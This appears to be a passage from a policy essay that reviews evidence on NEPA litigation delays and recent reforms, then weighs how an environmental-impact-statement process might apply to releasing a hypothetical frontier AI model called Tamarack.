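A project can lose years to a suit that the agency wins because investors have to decide before the court rules. A 500-megawatt solar plant costs about $845 million. If courts uphold 71 percent of challenged approvals, a bank financing a challenged plant faces a 29 percent chance that the court will find the approval faulty. Few banks would lend on those terms, so the developer waits even though no court has ordered it to. The extreme case is Cape Wind, a planned wind farm off Massachusetts. According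 to the Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, its developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but after six years of litigation the investors had given up and the utilities had cancelled their contracts to buy its power. The developer lost $100 million of his own money.

The 3.9-year figure probably overstates the usual delay. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, called the choice to study only appeals court decisions a fatal weakness, since many disputes end earlier. The institute then widened its data to more than 1,400 trial and appeals court cases in *The Procedural Hangover*, which found that the median project spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) judged this report better but still flawed, and said its recommendations ignored limitations the report had acknowledged. Some projects also go ahead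 during a suit, so time in court can exceed the actual delay.

*Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a 2025 report from the research group Resources for the Future, lets readers compare projects that were challenged in court with those that were not. According to Joule Post, challenged projects took 53 months to begin operating and unchallenged ones took 38. The 15-month difference is an upper estimate of the delay the suits caused, because projects on bad sites attract lawsuits and would have taken longer anyway.

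Fifteen months could be Tamarack's whole commercial life. But the mechanism that delays a wind farm mostly doesn't apply to a finished model. Alder has already paid for the training and doesn't need a bank's consent to start selling, so it can earn money throughout the suit unless a court suspends the approval. Some customers might hesitate to build on a model whose approval a court could cancel, but a lawsuit should still delay an approved model much less than it delays an approved dam.

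### Staff, money and other laws

Ruple, Pleune and Heiny's *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (2022) provides the best evidence that NEPA is not the main cause of delay. It analysed about 41,000 decisions that the U.S. Forest Service completed between 2004 and 2020, and found that choosing a lighter level of review often did not make the decision faster. The causes of delay it identified were often only loosely connected to NEPA: small budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to send information, and the need to comply with other laws.

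Other research is broadly consistent with this. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over a project's life. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that full reviews took about 27 months for solar projects and 45 for wind, both less than the 54-month average. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* notes that much of a project's timeline falls outside the formal review.

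These findings fit the earlier calculation for AI reviews, in which a staff shortage delayed approvals more than a comment period did. But they don't fully rule out the procedure as a cause of delay. An official who fears a lawsuit will study more than the decision requires, and the extra months will appear in the data as a heavy workload. Bennon and Wilson think the debate over reform has focused too much on the agencies' work and neglected the courts.

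There is less research on whether environmental review improves projects. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA: Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared what oil and gas companies in the Mountain West first proposed with what agencies approved, and found that the approved plans would do less environmental damage. That is encouraging, but both damage estimates were forecasts, and a company that expects to have to scale back its plan may propose more than it wants.

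### Alfalfa, from 2005 to 2011

The dispute over herbicide-tolerant alfalfa is the closest case to an AI release, because it concerned permission for a single product that could spread after sale. Monsanto had altered the plant to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller it sold as Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. But bees carry alfalfa pollen for miles, and organic growers feared that the new gene would get into their crops and drive away their customers.

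The Department of Agriculture wrote a short assessment and took comments on it. Most commenters were opposed. In June 2005 the department found no significant impact and approved the crop without conditions. Seed growers and environmental groups sued the following February.

In February 2007 a federal judge in California ruled that the department should have prepared a full statement, because it had not properly examined how far the gene would spread to other farmers' alfalfa or whether heavier use of one weedkiller would breed resistant weeds. The judge cancelled the approval and stopped nearly all new planting from the end of March, though farmers who had already planted the crop could keep growing it under conditions.

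Monsanto appealed, lost, and went to the Supreme Court, where it won seven to one in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The Court held that a NEPA violation does not automatically justify an injunction. It also held that the judge had gone too far in banning planting everywhere and in barring the department from partially approving the crop, for example with minimum distances between fields. But Monsanto had not contested the cancellation of the crop's approval, so farmers still could not plant new fields.

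The department published its full statement in December 2010. It had studied an approval with isolation distances and geographical limits, but in January 2011 it approved the crop without conditions, as it had in 2005. It also promised research on keeping seed pure and revived an advisory committee on how different kinds of farmers could coexist. Opponents sued again, and in 2013 an appeals court upheld the approval. The court reasoned that once the department had decided the crop was not a plant pest, it had no power to keep regulating the crop.

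Planting had stopped for three years and ten months, and the legal position was the same at the end as at the start. This gives critics of NEPA a strong example, but the growers had been right about the risk. In 2015 Greene and colleagues, mostly government scientists, reported finding the altered gene in wild alfalfa along roadsides in seed-growing areas of California, Idaho and Washington.

Much of the delay came from the department's attempt to save time. Answering the question about pollen in 2005 would probably have taken another year or two, but the first suit would have been much weaker. An AI agency that did not answer the utilities' letter about pumps would run the same risk. The case also shows the limits of a duty to study, since no finding about contamination could have given the department grounds to refuse the crop.

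### How Congress, the courts and the White House cut NEPA back

Since 2023 all three branches of government have weakened the act. Congress acted first, in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of that year, which set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for a full statement. It also limited assessments to 75 pages and statements to 150, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. The limits exclude appendices, so an agency can comply by moving text into them. The council's 1978 regulations had already called for statements of under 150 pages in normal cases, but agencies went on to produce statements of 600 pages.

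An agency can also extend a deadline after consulting the applicant, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business group, thinks such caveats leave the deadline with little effect. About 41 percent of the environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took two years or less. But a typical one had started in 2022, before the deadline existed, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the deadlines work.

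The Supreme Court followed in May 2025 with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. A lower court cancelled the approval because the board had not adequately studied the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who heard the case voted to reverse that decision. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and how thoroughly, and that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kavanaugh's complaint that NEPA had become "a blunt and haphazard tool employed by project opponents".

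That limit would be a serious flaw in an AI statute. Most of the danger from Tamarack comes from what other people would do with it, much as most of the railway's effect on the climate came from oil that other companies would drill and burn. A developer could argue that an attack on a water plant is a separate project and therefore outside the review. Congress would need to say explicitly that foreseeable misuse counts as an effect of the release.

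The White House withdrew the council's regulations in early 2025. Those regulations, not the act, had set the 45-day comment period for drafts. According to Paul Hastings' *Environmental Groups Challenge Interior Department’s New NEPA Procedures*, the Interior Department then used an interim final rule in July 2025 to rescind most of its own regulations, moved its procedures into a non-binding handbook and cut back public comment. Environmental groups sued that December. For AI, the lesson is to put the comment period in the statute, where a new administration can't remove it by rescinding a rule.

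The largest change is only days old. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records that President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3. Joule Post describes the new rules for suits under NEPA:

- Opponents have 150 days to sue, instead of up to six years.
- They must allege direct harm, and they can raise only issues that they raised themselves during the comment period.
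- A court that finds a review inadequate can send it back for correction, but the approval stays in force and the project can proceed.
- A court cannot issue a preliminary injunction for a violation of NEPA alone.

The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a supporter's guide to the bill as introduced, lists writing public comment into NEPA among the bill's aims. Bookbinder (2026), a critic of the same version, argued that it would effectively repeal NEPA, because an agency has little reason to do a careful study if even the worst one can't endanger the project. The 150-day limit for filing suit didn't trouble him, since opponents who have followed a review know quickly whether they want to sue. He also admitted that the ban on cancelling approvals changes less than it seems, because courts had already become reluctant to cancel one when the agency would probably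 reach the same result again.

Bookbinder's point about incentives is persuasive and is the main reason not to copy the new law for AI. The law keeps the expensive part of the procedure, the study, but removes most of the pressure to do it well. Its rule on comments also means that anyone who might want to sue must now raise every possible objection in advance, so agencies can expect longer comments.

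Early results exist only for the older reforms. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* found that courts still defer to agencies after *Seven County*, and that challengers now spend less effort attacking an agency's methods and more on proving that it ignored concrete evidence. Some still win, as in a case described by the National Law Review, where a court found the plans for logging 16,500 acres near Yellowstone insufficient and held that the approvals could not stand. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) considered the act "dramatically weakened" even before the December law, which gives agencies until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

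### Impact statements for AI

Several scholars have proposed a version of NEPA for software. Andrew Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) proposed that police departments publish an "algorithmic impact statement", open to public comment, before adopting crime-prediction software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, extended the idea to public agencies in general. It also added access for outside researchers and a way for affected people to challenge a system.

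Some governments require impact assessments for AI that are milder than environmental review. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they automate a decision about people. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as outside review. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told agencies to complete an impact assessment before using "high-impact" AI. Both policies cover only the government's own use of AI. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would extend assessments to private companies that automate important decisions, such as who gets a loan. Its sponsors have introduced it repeatedly since 2019, but Congress has not passed it.

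None of these was written for a frontier model, whose developer can't list all its uses. Selbst also warned, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), that companies may fill in assessments with the aim of avoiding liability. California and the FRONTIER Act call for release-day reports, which carry the same risk. These reports resemble an impact statement, but they have no draft or comment period, and no decision follows them.

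Two parts of NEPA would still be worth borrowing. The first is the comparison of alternatives, because a developer writing its own report has no reason to include the option it likes least. For Tamarack, the agency would have to compare Alder's plan with at least three others: giving the utilities access six months early, blocking work on industrial control software, and not releasing the model.

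The second is the programmatic review, in which an agency studies a whole policy or group of projects once and then writes short assessments that rely on that study. Each year, an AI agency could publish a full study of models that attack industrial software, covering which pumps are exposed, how long repairs take and which safeguards have failed. Its review of Tamarack would then deal only with what was new. Most of the public's work would go into the yearly study, which would not delay any release.

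A licensing law for AI could trigger the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) by accident, since a federal permit for a private activity can be a major federal action. Courts have excused the EPA from NEPA when it registers pesticides, because Congress had given pesticide law its own procedure. An AI statute should contain an express exemption, or the agency may have to write environmental documents as well as licensing documents for every model.

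### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Environmental review | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Thousands of companies, states and cities | A handful of developers |
| After approval | A railway stays where the agency studied it | The developer may change the product every week |
| Rivals abroad | Nobody else can build the same railway | A foreign company may release a similar model |
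| Place of harm | Mostly near the project | Anywhere |
| Undoing a mistake | Possible before construction, difficult after it | Possible for a hosted model, impossible for downloaded weights |

Frontier AI models would be easier to review than projects under NEPA because they come from only a few developers. Dozens of agencies conduct NEPA reviews, and many of them rarely prepare a full environmental impact statement, while a single office could review every frontier model and learn from each. But the same few companies would get to know that office very well, which creates the risk of regulatory capture described in the research.

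AI systems are harder to review because they can change weekly. Under NEPA, an agency may have to supplement its study when a project changes substantially or significant new information appears. If that duty were applied literally to software, it would never end. It would need a measurable trigger, like the one that would determine when a new version of a model requires a full docket.

Competition from abroad limits what a delay can achieve. If a foreign company is four months from releasing an equally capable model with weaker filters, a six-month review of Tamarack protects the pumps for four months at most. After that, the utilities face the danger anyway and still can't use Tamarack to find flaws in their systems. The delay achieves very little unless the utilities know to start replacing software, so whoever runs such a review should warn the people at risk on its first day, privately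 if necessary.

Harm from AI may fall anywhere, so there are no neighbours to attend hearings and sue, as there are for a planned pipeline. The Constitution already limits who has standing to sue, and the December law's requirement of direct harm would also exclude almost everyone Tamarack endangers. An AI agency could not rely on local opposition to find its mistakes, so it would have to seek out people such as pump engineers and pay some of them for their time.

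The case for study before a decision is stronger for published weights than for most roads, because publication is irreversible. A correction six months after Alder posted the files would change nothing, just as the full study of alfalfa in 2010 could not remove the gene from the roadsides.
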